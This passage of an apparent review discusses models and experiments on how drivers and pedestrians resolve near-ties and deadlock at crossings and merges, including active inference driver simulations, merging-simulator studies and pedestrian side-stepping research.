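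Experiments with people give the model some support, but not for deadlock between two drivers. The collision avoidance study simulated one driver responding to a car on a fixed course. The researchers tuned the model's parameters by hand on two kinds of emergency, then tested it on a third, in which a car turned into the driver's path at an intersection. The model's median reaction times were mostly within 0.2 seconds of those recorded in a Canadian driving-simulator study. The two-car version has not been tested against human behavior in this way, because suitable data were not readily available. Its percentages therefore describe how the model behaves and are not estimates of how often real drivers get stuck.

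When the cars have only movement to go on, a driver's prediction of the other car does not depend on the driver's own plan, and this simplification probably has a large effect on deadlock. Driver A can foresee that B might brake, but not that B might brake *because* A has set off. Schumann and colleagues argue that explicit "if I do this, they will do that" reasoning may matter less on the road than people have assumed. That is plausible for moving traffic but more doubtful for two stationary cars, since a driver who expected the other to hold back would have a good reason to edge forward, and these drivers never have that reason.

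### How a small lead stops being useful

Both cars start at 10 m/s, the assumed speed limit. A starts 65 m from the crossing, and B starts either the same distance away or 1.5, 3, 5, 15 or 25 m further back. The researchers ran the model 50 times for each of B's starting positions, because the drivers sample their predictions and plans at random, so each run is slightly different.

When movement was the only cue, A always went first if it led by 5 m or more. With smaller leads, B sometimes went first, and sometimes neither did. When the cars started level, about 48% of runs ended in deadlock.

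A rough calculation, which is separate from the study, shows why a lead of a metre or two is worth so little. Suppose a driver predicts the difference between the two arrival times with an error that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. The chance that the trailing car actually arrives first is then as follows:

| Lead at 10 m/s | Time gap | Trailing car arrives first |
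|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0 s | 50% |
| 1.5 m | 0.15 s | 38% |
| 3 m | 0.3 s | 27% |
| 5 m | 0.5 s | 16% |
| 15 m | 1.5 s | 0.1% |

With a lead of 1.5 m, the driver in front can hardly tell that it is in front. Even at 5 m, it would be wrong about one time in six, which is far too often if being wrong means a crash. So the lead alone can't explain why A always got through safely at that distance. A got through because B usually braked first, which made A's lead clear.

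In a near-tie, both drivers have about the same reason to brake, so they brake at about the same time. If they also brake about equally hard, the lead stays near zero and can even pass to the other driver. Suppose A leads by 1.5 m and starts to brake at 2 m/s², and B does the same one second later. A loses 1 m of its lead in that second. It is then 2 m/s slower than B, so it loses the remaining half metre a quarter of a second later.

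A car also becomes harder to predict once it has braked. A car 20 m from the crossing at a steady 10 m/s arrives in 2 seconds. If it speeds up to 11 m/s, about the most that these drivers expect of each other, it arrives only 0.2 seconds sooner. Once the same car has slowed to 2 m/s and is 5 m away, it would take 2.5 seconds at constant speed. But it could also stop altogether, or accelerate at 2 m/s² and arrive in about 1.4 seconds, about a second sooner, without breaking any limit.

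Once both cars have stopped, the lead does little to determine who goes first. A car that accelerates from rest at 2 m/s² takes 2.2 seconds to cover 5 m and 2.5 seconds to cover 6.5 m. If both set off together, the closer car arrives only 0.3 seconds earlier, so its driver loses the lead by hesitating for a third of a second. Neither driver knows when the other will set off, and that uncertainty is likely to be much larger than 0.3 seconds.

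### Three runs with movement alone

In the first of three runs that Schumann and colleagues describe in detail, A leads by 5 m. At the start, both drivers foresee a possible collision, B because A might slow down and A because B might speed up. Since speeding up would break the speed limit, A gives it little weight and accumulates surprise more slowly than B. After 3.8 seconds, B reaches the threshold and brakes. By then A is 27 m from the crossing and B is 32 m away, so B could not get there first even at 11 m/s. A perceives the braking at 4.4 seconds, predicts that its lead will grow, and crosses without slowing down.

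Even in the version without priority rules, the speed limit gives the two drivers different reasons to worry, which makes the trailing driver more likely to yield.

In the second run, the cars start level. Both drivers accumulate surprise at a similar rate and begin to brake at the same time, each intending to let the other pass. By chance, A brakes slightly harder, which puts B a little ahead. A responds by slowing further, and this gives B enough confidence to cross. The outcome is the same kind as in the first run, but it comes later and after both drivers have lost speed.

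The third run is the deadlock described earlier, in which the cars start level, brake about equally hard and stop, and each driver expects the other to pull out. Errors about position make this worse, because A and B each believe the other is further ahead than it really is. Each therefore has a reason to think the other is better placed to go, and no norm lets either rule out that the other will go.

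The drivers in all three runs are identical programs, like the agents in the symmetry proof, but the proof does not apply to them because they sample their plans at random. In about half of the level runs, that randomness was enough to separate them. It works only if it visibly changes how they move before they stop. While they are still rolling, if one brakes slightly harder, both see the change in positions and speeds and react to it. Once they have stopped, small differences in their plans no longer show, because both plan to stay put.

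### Adding norms and signals

The researchers then repeated the simulations with two norms added, with two signals added, and with all four. Under the norms, both cars had to stop at a stop sign, and the first to arrive had priority. With the signals, a driver could ask what the other intended or announce an intention to yield.

| What the drivers could use | Deadlock when level | Other leads |
|---|---|---|
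| Movement only | about 48% | Leader always first from 5 m up |
| Movement and norms | 20% | Some deadlocks and some reversals of order, even at large leads |
| Movement and signals | 0% | No deadlocks, though the leader sometimes yields at small leads |
| Movement, norms and signals | 0% | A few deadlocks |

Each percentage in the middle column is fairly imprecise because it comes from only 50 runs. The study's method for calculating error bars gives 95% confidence intervals of roughly 35% to 61% for movement alone, 11% to 33% for norms, and 0% to 7% for each version with signals. The ranking of movement, norms and signals is clear enough, but signals may not be quite as reliable as the zeros suggest, both because there were so few runs and because of the way the model handles signals.

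Norms help in two ways. The stop sign makes both drivers brake much more than they otherwise would, and the longer braking gives random differences more time to add up. The priority rule then lets a driver act on a much smaller lead, because being slightly ahead is enough to have priority. In one run, the cars start level and slow down together from 10 to about 2 m/s. A keeps a slight lead and comes to a complete stop after 9.4 seconds. It concludes that it has priority, expects that B still has to stop, and goes.

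Norms also lower the risk of a collision that drivers predict as they approach. In the level run with movement alone, this predicted risk adds as much as 0.1 per step to a driver's accumulated surprise. With a stop sign, it adds only about 0.03 per step at the start of braking, because each driver expects the other to stop.

### How the stop sign creates new deadlocks

At a lead of 15 or 25 m, movement alone always settled the order. Adding the norms, which tell drivers who has priority, caused deadlock in some of those runs and led B to go first in others.

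The reason is how the model applies the "first come, first go" rule. A simulated driver judges priority by which car is closer to the crossing when the driver completes its own stop, not by which car stopped first, and it never revises that judgment. A car counts as having stopped if its speed falls below 1 km/h anywhere between about 19 m and 4 m from the middle of the crossing.

Suppose A has a large lead, brakes early and stops 15 m from the middle. B is still further away, so A gives itself priority. B arrives later, brakes late and hard, and stops 5 m from the middle while A is only just moving off. B is now closer, so it gives itself priority too. These distances are invented, but Schumann and colleagues describe a run like this. A detected that B was not behaving as if it would yield, stopped expecting it to follow the rule, and braked, so B went first. The researchers think the same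 combination of early and late braking probably causes the deadlocks at large leads.

They argue that the reversal is not just an artifact of the program, because earlier research found that people can read another road user's caution as an offer to yield. But some of the new deadlocks must come from the way the rule is written. If both drivers had recorded who stopped first, both would have concluded that A had priority in the example. And if both had been required to stop at a marked line, A could not have ended up 10 m behind B after leading it all the way.

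The remaining deadlocks in level starts have a simpler cause. Each driver can assign priority to the other, as happened in the stop-sign run described earlier, where the drivers completed their stops only 0.6 seconds apart and lagging perception misled them both.

Two drivers can also make the opposite mistake and both claim priority. In a run with both norms and signals, each driver stopped, judged that it was ahead, and started to go. Driver B soon realised that they would collide and gave way, so A crossed first. The yielding signal played no part. In the version with norms alone, where both drivers could also claim priority, cars collided in fewer than 1% of runs.

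The drivers' mistake lasts longer when both yield than when both claim priority. If both claim priority, they both move, and each quickly sees from the movement that something is wrong. If both yield, they are safer, but neither moves, so neither learns anything new.

### Why signals work so well in the model

A simulated driver asks about the other's intention when the answer is worth more than the effort of asking. In a simplified form of the model's equations, the value of asking depends only on *p*, the driver's estimate of the probability that the other intends to yield:

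value of asking = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) − 0.125

The first two terms are the entropy of the driver's belief, a standard measure of uncertainty, which peaks at 0.69 when *p* is 0.5. The last term is the penalty for asking with a signal, normally 0.125. The driver asks when *p* is 0.5, and also at 0.9, where the entropy is still 0.33. At *p* = 0.99 the entropy is only 0.06, so the driver does not ask. Near a stop sign, the penalty is ten times as high, 1.25, until the driver has stopped. This is more than the maximum entropy, so drivers have no reason to ask before then.

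A simulated driver that notices the question and expects to arrive second has to reply. The penalty is 10,000 for failing to reply, and the same for signalling that it will yield when it doesn't intend to. The penalty for the effort of signalling is only 0.125, so drivers are practically certain to cooperate and signal honestly.

A simulated driver gives a yielding signal much more weight than the absence of one, so one clear signal outweighs a fair amount of time without one. Once the driver is certain that the other car has signalled, futures in which that car goes first keep only 2% of their original weight. The model applies the same factor to futures in which someone runs a stop sign or ignores a priority rule. A driver may also disregard the priority rule once the other has signalled that it will yield.

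A believed signal and a rule may have equal force, but signals resolved every level start and norms resolved only 80% of them. The likely reason is that each driver applies the rule to its own view of the road, and in a near-tie those views can disagree. A signal is a single event that lets both drivers know the sender has offered to yield.

In one run, the two simulated drivers start level, and after 3.4 seconds both brake and ask each other what they intend. Neither fully registers the question. At 4.6 seconds, B has become uncertain enough to ask again. Braking a little harder has put A slightly behind, so at 5.2 seconds it replies that it will yield, and from 6 seconds it signals this continuously. B accelerates and crosses.

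Signals also helped at the stop sign. In another run, each driver assigned priority to the other, as in the deadlock above, but this time A asked what B intended, B signalled that it would yield, and A became confident that B would stay where it was. When A had a 3 m lead, it decided to go before any exchange. It still asked what B intended, got no reply, and went ahead because it trusted its own priority. Schumann and colleagues suggest this pattern helps explain why real road users seldom signal explicitly, since movement and norms usually settle the matter first.

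The model makes signalling look easier than it is. Its drivers perceive signals equally well at any distance and speed, although a hand gesture behind a windscreen is hard to see from 40 m away. The model does not specify what the signals are, and drivers cannot accidentally misunderstand them. Drivers also don't consider that the other may have missed their signal. The zeros in the table therefore show the effect of honest signals that are received and understood, and the model omits most of the ways a signal could fail to be.

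In the model, only signals change a driver's estimate of whether the other driver intends to yield. If B is 25 m behind and braking hard, A's estimate stays the same, so A may ask whether B will yield even though the braking makes the answer clear. When A perceives a yielding signal, it revises its plan at once instead of waiting for surprise to accumulate. A can therefore act sooner on a signal than on braking, which may explain some of the advantage of signals.

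It would be more realistic for movement, rules and signals all to inform the same belief but, as noted in the paper, such a belief could confirm itself. A driver who thought the other was going to yield would predict yielding movements, and might then treat those predictions as evidence.

In a related model by Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo (2022), two agents have to press the same button, red or blue, without having agreed on which. Each infers the other's goal from its movements, and also chooses movements that make its own goal easy to infer. The simulated drivers infer each other's goals but don't try to reveal their own. B can learn something when A brakes early, but A does not brake early in order to inform B.

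### When the signal is false

Trusting the other driver to yield ends a deadlock, but it can also cause a crash. To test this, Schumann and colleagues replaced driver B with a program that signalled that it would yield but kept driving at 10 m/s. Driver A was the normal model, and its lead varied from 0 to 10 m.

In one run, A leads by 4 m. At 4.4 seconds it re-plans and, trusting the signal, decides it can cross safely by accelerating slightly. Its estimate of the collision risk falls by more than a factor of ten. But B does not slow down, and over the next second A gradually trusts the signal less. At 5.8 seconds it re-plans again and brakes, but by then braking can only make the collision less severe.

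A trusted B's promise to yield for so long because B could still have kept it by braking late. When A first re-planned, B was 25 m from the middle of the crossing and could have stopped about 4 m short of it by braking at about 2.4 m/s², which is firm but ordinary. When A re-planned again, B was 11 m away and would have needed about 7 m/s² to stop at the same point, which is close to an emergency stop. For most of the time in between, a car that was going to yield late would have looked the same as one that was not going to yield at all.

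Most of the collisions happened when A's lead was between about 3.5 and 5.5 m. With a larger lead, A got across first and the false signal did no harm. Geometry makes this upper limit plausible. Two cars that are 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, crossing at right angles at the same constant speed, miss each other only if one leads by at least 6.3 m, the sum of their length and width. With a lead of 5.5 m, A can gain the remaining 0.8 m by accelerating at 0.5 m/s² for 1.8 seconds.

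With a smaller lead, A took the possibility of a collision seriously sooner and began to brake while there was still time. An intermediate lead was large enough to make the signal believable but too small for A to clear the crossing if the signal was false.

This result is a problem for the idea that signals will make near-ties safe. A 4 m lead at 10 m/s is a time gap of 0.4 seconds, just below the lead at which movement alone reliably settled the order. The order is still in some doubt at that gap, so a signal can help, but a false signal is also most dangerous there. The test is extreme, though, because B is a machine that signals falsely and never brakes, whereas a human driver who had signalled by mistake would usually try to stop.

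A norm can mislead a driver in the same way. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (August 2026) used the same intersection in *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* to study how a simulated driver's emotions might change during a conflict. A was on the priority road with a lead of 3.25 m, and B faced a give-way sign. In half of the 128 intersection simulations, B ignored the sign and kept its speed. A began to lose trust in B after about 3 seconds, when B would have had to brake more and more sharply to comply. In some runs A gave up its priority and braked at 5 seconds, in time to avoid B, but in others it reacted too late and they collided.

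No human data supports these simulations either, but the earlier collision avoidance study offers an indirect check. In one of its scenarios, a car turned right on a red light without yielding, into the path of a driver who had a green light. Many of the human participants crashed, and so did the model. When Schumann and colleagues removed the model's expectation that other drivers follow the rules, it reacted sooner and avoided nearly every collision. But the same change made it unrealistically cautious in ordinary traffic, because it had to prepare for every movement the other car could physically make, which is much the same problem that two stationary drivers have at an empty crossing.

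## How do people settle a near-tie by movement alone?

In simulations by Schumann and colleagues, two drivers who started level and could only watch each other move got stuck about half the time. People did better at a similar task. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) had pairs of people drive towards a point where two lanes merged, with no right of way and no way to talk. Nobody came to a complete stop in 990 trials, although 28 ended in a collision.

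### Two lanes and a merge point

The nine pairs sat in the same room with a screen between them and wore noise-cancelling headphones that played music. Each participant saw both cars from above on a monitor and controlled one of them with an accelerator and brake, without having to steer. The cars first passed through a 50 m tunnel, where the drivers could see both cars' speeds but not change them. The drivers took control once both cars were out of the tunnel, which ended 50 m before the merge point.

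The researchers asked the drivers to keep to their starting speed but avoid a collision. The steering wheel vibrated if a driver strayed too far from that speed, and a collision brought both drivers a 20-second penalty, slightly longer than a trial. That is mild compared with a real crash. In the crossing game, a milder penalty for colliding makes both drivers more willing to go, which may partly explain why nobody got stuck.

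A near-tie is easier to settle when two cars are merging than when they are crossing, because one car only has to drop a car's length behind the other and then both can continue in the same lane.

The researchers used 11 starting conditions, and each pair drove each one ten times, in random order. In every condition, the cars would have collided if neither driver had done anything. The conditions differed in speed, which was either equal or 0.8 m/s higher for one car, and in projected headway, the lead one car would have at the merge point if both kept their starting speed. This headway was 0, 2 or 4 m, measured from front bumper to front bumper. The cars were 4.5 m long, so there would have been no conflict with a headway greater than that.

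The table shows who went first in the trials without a collision:

| Starting condition | Who went first |
|---|---|
| No difference | Each driver about half the time |
| One driver 4 m ahead at the merge point, same speed | Always the driver ahead |
| One driver 4 m ahead and slower | Always the driver ahead |
| One driver 2 m ahead and slower | The driver ahead in all but one trial |
| One driver 4 m ahead and faster | Usually the driver ahead |
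| Neither ahead, one driver slower | Usually the slower driver |

At equal speeds, a lead of 4 m decided the order every time. At the speeds in this experiment, around 10 m/s, that is a time gap of about 0.4 seconds. The simulated drivers of Schumann and colleagues needed a lead of 5 m. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because it is much easier to see who is ahead from above than through a windscreen.

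Some of this regularity comes from the choice of conditions. After a pilot study, Siebinga and colleagues avoided starts where they expected the advantage to pass from one driver to the other, except for the exact tie, because they wanted cases with a fairly clear outcome. The experiment therefore shows little about how quickly the order becomes uncertain as a lead shrinks towards zero.

This study gives a reason to be careful about judging drivers' character by who goes first. An earlier study of congested highways classed drivers as "rude" if they overtook a merging car and "courteous" if they slowed down to let it in. But in most of the unequal starts in this study, the same driver went first in every pair, so a driver who doesn't let someone in may simply have been ahead.

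### Why the faster driver usually went second

The last row of the table looks odd because one might expect the faster car to arrive first. Siebinga and colleagues summarised the pattern with a logistic regression, a statistical model of the odds that a given driver goes first. Each extra metre of projected headway roughly tripled those odds. Driving 0.8 m/s faster, with the same projected headway, divided the odds by about 15.

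The cars' positions when the drivers took control explain this. If two cars are due to reach the merge point together, the faster one must start further back. The approach took about five seconds, so a car that was 0.8 m/s faster had to leave the tunnel about 4 m behind. The two drivers saw a slower car clearly in front and a faster one catching up, and they usually let the slower car stay in front.

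A rearrangement of the regression, which is not in the study, shows that speed did not count against a driver as such. Let *x* be a driver's lead in metres on leaving the tunnel, and *u* how much faster that driver is in metres per second. Over five seconds the projected headway is *x* + 5*u*. The regression then gives

log-odds of going first = 1.15(*x* + 5*u*) − 3.41*u* = 1.15*x* + 2.34*u*

This formula leaves out a small constant that favours the driver on the right. For a given visible lead, the faster driver was more likely to go first. By this formula, when two cars left the tunnel level with each other and one was 0.8 m/s faster, the faster one went first in nearly 90% of trials.

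If drivers had considered only who would arrive first, they would have given speed a weight of 5 × 1.15, or 5.75. They gave it only about 40% of that. In a later paper, the same researchers suggested that people may underestimate differences in speed, or that a driver who is behind would rather brake than accelerate. Either would favour the car that is visibly in front.

The time gap alone is therefore not enough to predict who goes first. Two cars can be due at the merge point at the same instant without their drivers seeing it as a tie.

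### How long it takes to settle the order

Siebinga and colleagues measured how hard a conflict was by its conflict resolution time, which runs from the moment both drivers have control until the first moment they would no longer collide if both held their current speeds.

A conflict can be over in this sense well before there is a visible gap. Suppose two cars leave the tunnel level at 10 m/s, and A accelerates at 0.5 m/s² while B brakes equally hard. After one second, A is only half a metre in front but is 1 m/s faster. If both hold their speeds for the remaining four seconds, A gains another 4 m, which is just enough to avoid a collision. The conflict resolution time is therefore about one second, although the cars still look level at that point. If B brakes and A holds its speed, it takes more than two seconds.

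The median time to resolution was longest when neither driver had an advantage, and shortest when one driver had a projected headway and the speeds were equal. Resolution also took a long time when the drivers started at different speeds but neither had a projected headway.

The time to resolve the conflict also depended on who ended up going first. A second regression gives about 1.6 seconds for a level start, minus a quarter of a second for every metre of headway held by the driver who ended up going first. When one driver started both 4 m ahead and faster, the conflict took about half a second to resolve if that driver went first and about 1.8 seconds if the other did. Pairs could overturn the obvious order, but doing so took longer, and the whole approach lasted only five seconds.

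The drivers pressed a pedal to some level, held it there, and then changed abruptly to another level, so their speed graphs consist of straight lines with sharp corners. Siebinga and colleagues take this as evidence against models in which drivers constantly look for the best action. The drivers seem instead to have picked a plan that was good enough and kept it until it stopped working well enough.

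Many drivers accelerated or braked the moment they gained control. In most trials without a collision, one driver's first move was to speed up and the other's was to slow down. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that both drivers had already formed matching ideas about who would go first while still in the tunnel.

That is convincing for the unequal starts, where both drivers could see who was in front. In a level start neither had that clue, and some matching first moves would happen by chance. The researchers acknowledge that each pair may also have learned each other's habits over their 110 trials together, which strangers at a real junction could not have done. The level start had the most collisions, five in 90 trials, but the numbers are too small to conclude much from the difference.

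Two people on foot similarly share the adjustment. *A Utility Maximization Model of Pedestrian and Driver Interactions* (Lin, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments by Olivier and colleagues in which two people walked along crossing diagonals in a room, with a curtain that hid them from each other at first. The walker who would reach the crossing point sooner tended to speed up and pass first, while the other slowed down. When both adjust, each change in speed confirms the order that the other walker already expects.

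### A plan, a belief and a limit on risk

*Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) proposes a general account of how two drivers can settle who goes first this way. The account, called the communication-enabled interaction framework, has four parts.

Each driver has a plan, a single fixed series of positions for the next few seconds, chosen for speed and comfort. Each driver also has a belief about the other, a probability distribution over where the other car will be at each of several future moments. Drivers communicate when one shows their plan through how the car moves, or through a signal such as an indicator, and the other uses this to update their belief.

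The last part is risk. A driver keeps comparing the plan with the belief, for instance by working out the probability that the two cars will overlap. As long as the risk stays below a personal threshold, the driver sticks to the plan, even if a better one exists. When the risk passes the threshold, the driver makes a new plan that brings the risk back down. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough.

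Suppose A will tolerate a risk of 0.5 and B a risk of 0.6. They approach a merge point level with each other, and the risk each perceives rises at the same rate. A reaches its limit first and brakes. B sees this, so its perceived risk falls before reaching 0.6 and it never has to act. To an onlooker, B seems pushy and A timid, but neither set out to win. If both had a limit of 0.5, they would act at the same moment and might well do the same thing.

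A difference in temperament can break a tie when position and speed do not. The active inference drivers all share one threshold, so they cannot break a tie this way.

### How closely the merging model matches people

In *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* (2024), Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink built a merging model on this framework and compared it with the experiment. They simulated a counterpart for each of the 18 participants and ran the same 990 trials.

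Each simulated driver has two risk thresholds. If the perceived risk rises above the upper one, the driver changes plan to avoid a collision. If it stays below the lower one for a while, the driver goes back to normal driving. Both thresholds shift with the cars' positions and speeds, so a driver who is behind has more reason to act than one in front.

The simulated drivers collided in 29 trials and the human drivers in 28. The average gap at the merge point was 4.8 m in the model and 4.5 m in the experiment. Like people, the simulated drivers held a pedal steady and then changed it abruptly. The driver who went first in the model was usually the one who went first in the experiment.

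The model also captured differences in how pairs divided the accelerating and braking. In one pair, the driver on the left did nearly all of it while the one on the right hardly reacted. Their simulated counterparts had upper thresholds of 0.49 and 0.63. In another pair, both drivers contributed, and the thresholds were 0.54 and 0.52. So the cars' positions and speeds largely determined who went first, but how much each driver did to settle it depended on the individual drivers.

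The model fits well, but this isn't an independent test, because Siebinga and colleagues fitted each participant's thresholds, and the shifts in those thresholds, to data from this same experiment. They set another ten parameters by hand. It is unknown whether the model's predictions would hold for a new pair of drivers or a different road.

Speed had less effect on who went first in the simulation than among people, perhaps because the simulated drivers are as willing to accelerate as to brake and do not systematically misjudge speed. The size of the gap in individual pairs and conditions also matched the human data only loosely.

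The error most relevant to deadlock is that simulated drivers sometimes came to a complete stop. In one condition, the same driver did this in two of ten trials. The driver on the left first accelerated, then switched to braking. By then, the driver on the right had already braked in response to the acceleration. With both cars slowing down, the only safe option was for the left car to stop.

Each simulated driver was reacting to a plan that the other had already dropped. People also had such misunderstandings, but theirs ended in a collision or a smaller correction, never a standstill. Siebinga and colleagues suspect that the standstills come from how the model handles errors in perceived speed or how it turns movements into beliefs, but they have not determined the cause.

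### Two pedestrians who pick the same side

The same framework can describe two pedestrians who meet head-on, step to the same side, and then both step back. *A Model of the Sidewalk Salsa* (Siebinga, 2024) simulates this livelock with two people walking towards each other at 1.3 m/s on a pavement 2.5 m wide and 15 m long.

Each simulated pedestrian's belief about the other person covers three possibilities: they carry on in their current direction, pass on the left, or pass on the right. Carrying on always has a weight of one half. The other half is split between left and right according to the other person's position and sideways movement. A pedestrian takes about half a second to notice a change in the other's speed or direction, so they can step aside before realising that the other has just stepped the same way.

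Siebinga ran the model 100 times in each of five situations and counted a run as a "sidewalk salsa" if both pedestrians switched strategy at least twice. The first choice of a side counts as one switch, so each pedestrian had to pick a side and then change to the other.

| Situation | Repeated side-steps | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 6 | 2 |
| Each starts 10 cm off the centre line, on different sides | 0 | 0 |
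| Risk thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7 instead of 0.65 for both | 0 | 0 |
| Matching beliefs about which side people pass on | 3 | 0 |
| Opposing beliefs | 26 | 25 |

Even when they started in perfect symmetry, 94 of 100 pairs got past each other without the full dance, because random perception errors soon broke the symmetry. A small offset or difference in risk threshold seems to have removed the problem. The pedestrian with the lower threshold moves aside early, and the other may not need to move at all.

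The beliefs in the last two rows are about what the other person will do. A pedestrian from a country where cars keep right might expect oncoming people to pass on their left, and so tend to move right. Two pedestrians who both expect this get past each other easily. But if one expects people on the left and the other expects them on the right, the first moves right and the second moves left, which puts them on the same side of the pavement because they are facing each other. The pedestrians in these runs would have done better with no expectation.

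Opposing beliefs have a clear effect, but the difference between 6 and 3 is uncertain because, with 100 runs each, the 95% confidence intervals overlap (roughly 3% to 12% and 1% to 8%). The results are therefore much stronger evidence that a clash of customs causes side-stepping than that a shared custom prevents it.

The model probably also exaggerates how much a small offset helps. Its pedestrians see each other's position without any error, so if they are offset sideways by 20 cm, both know immediately which side is free. Real people may not notice the offset, or may sway by a few centimetres as they walk. The collision count, however, is unrealistically high. As Siebinga points out, people who were stuck would say something or wave the other person past, but the simulated pedestrians can only keep trying.

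### Catching the side-step in the laboratory

Almost everyone has experienced this, but researchers have hardly ever recorded it. According to Siebinga, none of the many studies that tracked pedestrians in laboratories or on the street reported a case. One researcher told a journalist about trying and failing to reproduce it in a laboratory. So there is almost no data to check the 6% or the 26% against.

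Researchers have recorded briefer hesitation. In *Hesitant avoidance while walking*, Honma, Koyama and Kawamura (2015) had pairs of students who did not know each other walk towards each other along a line. A sound every half second set the pace, and marks on the floor fixed their first steps. The students then entered a free zone, either 20 cm or 2 m long, where they had to get past each other.

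In half of the trials, the experimenter told each person beforehand which way to go, and in the other half the walkers had to work it out themselves. Honma and colleagues counted how often someone started towards one side and then went to the other. This happened 57 times out of a possible 272 without instructions, and never with them. The 17 pairs also took longer to get through the free zone without instructions, but nobody touched anyone.

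These 57 moves are much less than a full side-stepping dance. Only one person had to change direction, and the first move could be tiny, since it counted if it exceeded the person's normal sideways sway of 8 to 25 mm.

In the trials with a wrong move, one person typically started moving sideways about half a second after the other. Honma and colleagues think the second person was unconsciously copying the first. That is possible, but Siebinga's model also allows half a second for noticing a change in the other's movement, so the second person may have chosen a side before noticing the first person's choice.

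Hesitation was worst when the walkers stepped in time with each other, had the longer free zone, and had started on different feet. Starting on different feet matters because the walkers face each other, so one's left foot is on the same side of the pair as the other's right. The effect of the longer zone is more surprising, since it gave people more room and more time to predict each other. Honma and colleagues argue that this caused the hesitation, because people with no time to think just picked a side.

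A newer experiment casts some doubt on that. In *Quantifying mutual hesitation and identifying kinematic predictors in near-collision avoidance in walking*, Sato, Keck and Cañal-Bruland (2026) used a similar layout but let people walk at their own pace. They tested 45 pairs in Germany and had to exclude one. They used free zones of 20 cm and 80 cm because, in pilot trials, zones of 1.4 m and 2 m made the task too easy to produce much hesitation.

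Sato and colleagues also counted hesitation differently. They objected that Honma and colleagues had added up individuals' hesitations, when what matters is something two people do together. They counted a trial as mutual hesitation if both walkers moved sideways in the same direction, within 0.15 seconds of each other, while still at risk of colliding. By this measure, the walkers hesitated in 9.2% of trials with the short zone and 8.3% with the longer one, so the extra room made almost no difference.

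About one meeting in eleven is a higher rate than most people experience, but the researchers had put the walkers on a collision course along a narrow corridor and told them to stay on the centre line until the last moment. On an ordinary pavement, people can drift apart long before they meet.

Sato and colleagues also recorded how the walkers' bodies turned in the last second before the first sidestep. When a pair passed smoothly, their heads turned away from each other earlier than in trials with hesitation. This difference appeared 0.43 seconds before the sidestep with the short zone and 0.31 seconds before it with the longer one. Shoulder and hip turns differed only with the longer zone, and only in about the last tenth of a second.

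This suggests that people watch each other's heads to tell where the other is going. But people who turn their heads early may have already decided which way to go, and that decision may be what helps, rather than the sight of the head turning. To separate the two explanations, Sato and colleagues propose hiding or altering a walker's head in virtual reality. They also cite an experiment by Murakami and colleagues in which pedestrians coordinated less well when one of them was busy with a phone, but no worse when sunglasses hid their eyes, so eye contact, at least, does not seem essential.

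### What it takes to model yielding and hesitation

When a driver meets a pedestrian, the two are no longer alike. One is faster, heavier and much less likely to get hurt. Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration*, asked which mental abilities a simulated driver and pedestrian need in order to behave as people do. They chose five habits that other researchers had observed on real roads:

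- Drivers who do not intend to yield speed up.
- Drivers who do intend to yield brake harder than they need to and stop well short.
- Pedestrians slow down before they cross in front of a car that is yielding.
- Pedestrians also slow down before they cross in front of a car that is not yielding, even if the gap is large enough.
- Pedestrians set off before a yielding car has fully stopped.

They then built dozens of versions of a model, from simple to complex, and tried each with a wide range of settings.

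A simulated road user who looks only half a second ahead and picks the action with the best immediate result already shows two of the five habits. As a pedestrian, it slows down for a yielding car and then sets off before the car has stopped. Simulated drivers sped up or stopped short only when they could both estimate what the other person intended and consider how the encounter would play out in the longer run.

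A driver who stops short brakes harder than necessary, which looks like a pure loss over the next half second. The driver has a reason to do it only if they realise that the pedestrian will then feel safe enough to cross sooner, which lets the driver get going again sooner. The active inference drivers cannot reason this way. The model of Markkula and colleagues includes this reasoning, but its drivers still sped up less than real drivers do when they were meant to go first.

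The hesitation in front of a car that isn't yielding came from errors in perception. Suppose a pedestrian judges that a car will arrive in four seconds, but could be wrong by a second either way. An extra second would gain the pedestrian very little, while one second less could make the crossing dangerous, so on average it makes sense to slow down. Two road users who are unsure of each other can both hold back for this reason, even if neither is timid.

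Only a model with all these abilities showed all five habits. Markkula and colleagues note that this does not prove people think this way. Simple learned reactions might produce the same behaviour, though it would take a large set of them.

They tested the model on an experiment that Amir Hossein Kalantari and other team members ran at the University of Leeds, in which a driver and a pedestrian had to settle who would go first. The driver sat in a car inside a driving simulator, while the pedestrian walked around a room with a virtual street projected on the walls and floor. Each could see the other in the virtual scene. There were 32 pairs and 1,280 trials. A tone sounded when the car was between 3 and 7 seconds away, and the pedestrian then stepped up to the kerb from behind an obstruction. Half the trials had a zebra crossing, which gave the pedestrian priority.

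The researchers asked both participants to imagine that they were late for a meeting so that nobody would be too passive, which makes the experiment a poor test of how often two polite people get stuck. Who went first depended on both the time gap and the zebra crossing, and the model predicted this well without being fitted to these trials. In other simulations, where a car and a pedestrian would have arrived at the same time and the pedestrian did not have clear priority, the car nearly always went first, as researchers have also observed on real roads.

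But with some settings, the model's simulated road users stopped and never set off again, so Markkula and colleagues had first discarded any setting in which either the driver or the pedestrian had still not entered the shared space after 20 seconds. The model therefore predicts well who goes first when someone does go, but its results don't show how often nobody goes.

The researchers attribute much of the problem to how their model makes decisions. A road user acts only when the estimated value of an action exceeds the value of doing nothing by a certain margin. The estimate is a running average, so it settles at a fixed level instead of growing over time. Suppose the margin is 0.2 and going is better than waiting by 0.1. The difference stays at about 0.1 however long the road user waits, so they keep waiting unless a random error pushes it over the margin. If the evidence added up over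 time instead, even a slight preference for going would eventually be enough.

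## When do rules and norms settle priority, and when do they fail?

If cars A and B met at an unmarked crossing in Germany instead of Britain, a rule would settle who goes first. Under "right before left", a driver gives way to any car coming from the right. If B comes from A's right, B goes first, even if both cars reach the crossing at the same time.

Movement settles who goes first only once one driver acts differently from the other. A rule can settle it earlier because it uses a difference that already exists and that both drivers can see. In the crossing game, any reason for A to go first applied equally to B, but only one driver is on the other's right. Drivers are also less likely to misapply this rule than "first come, first served", which sometimes misled simulated drivers at a stop sign when they arrived at nearly the same time.

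### How a norm picks one order

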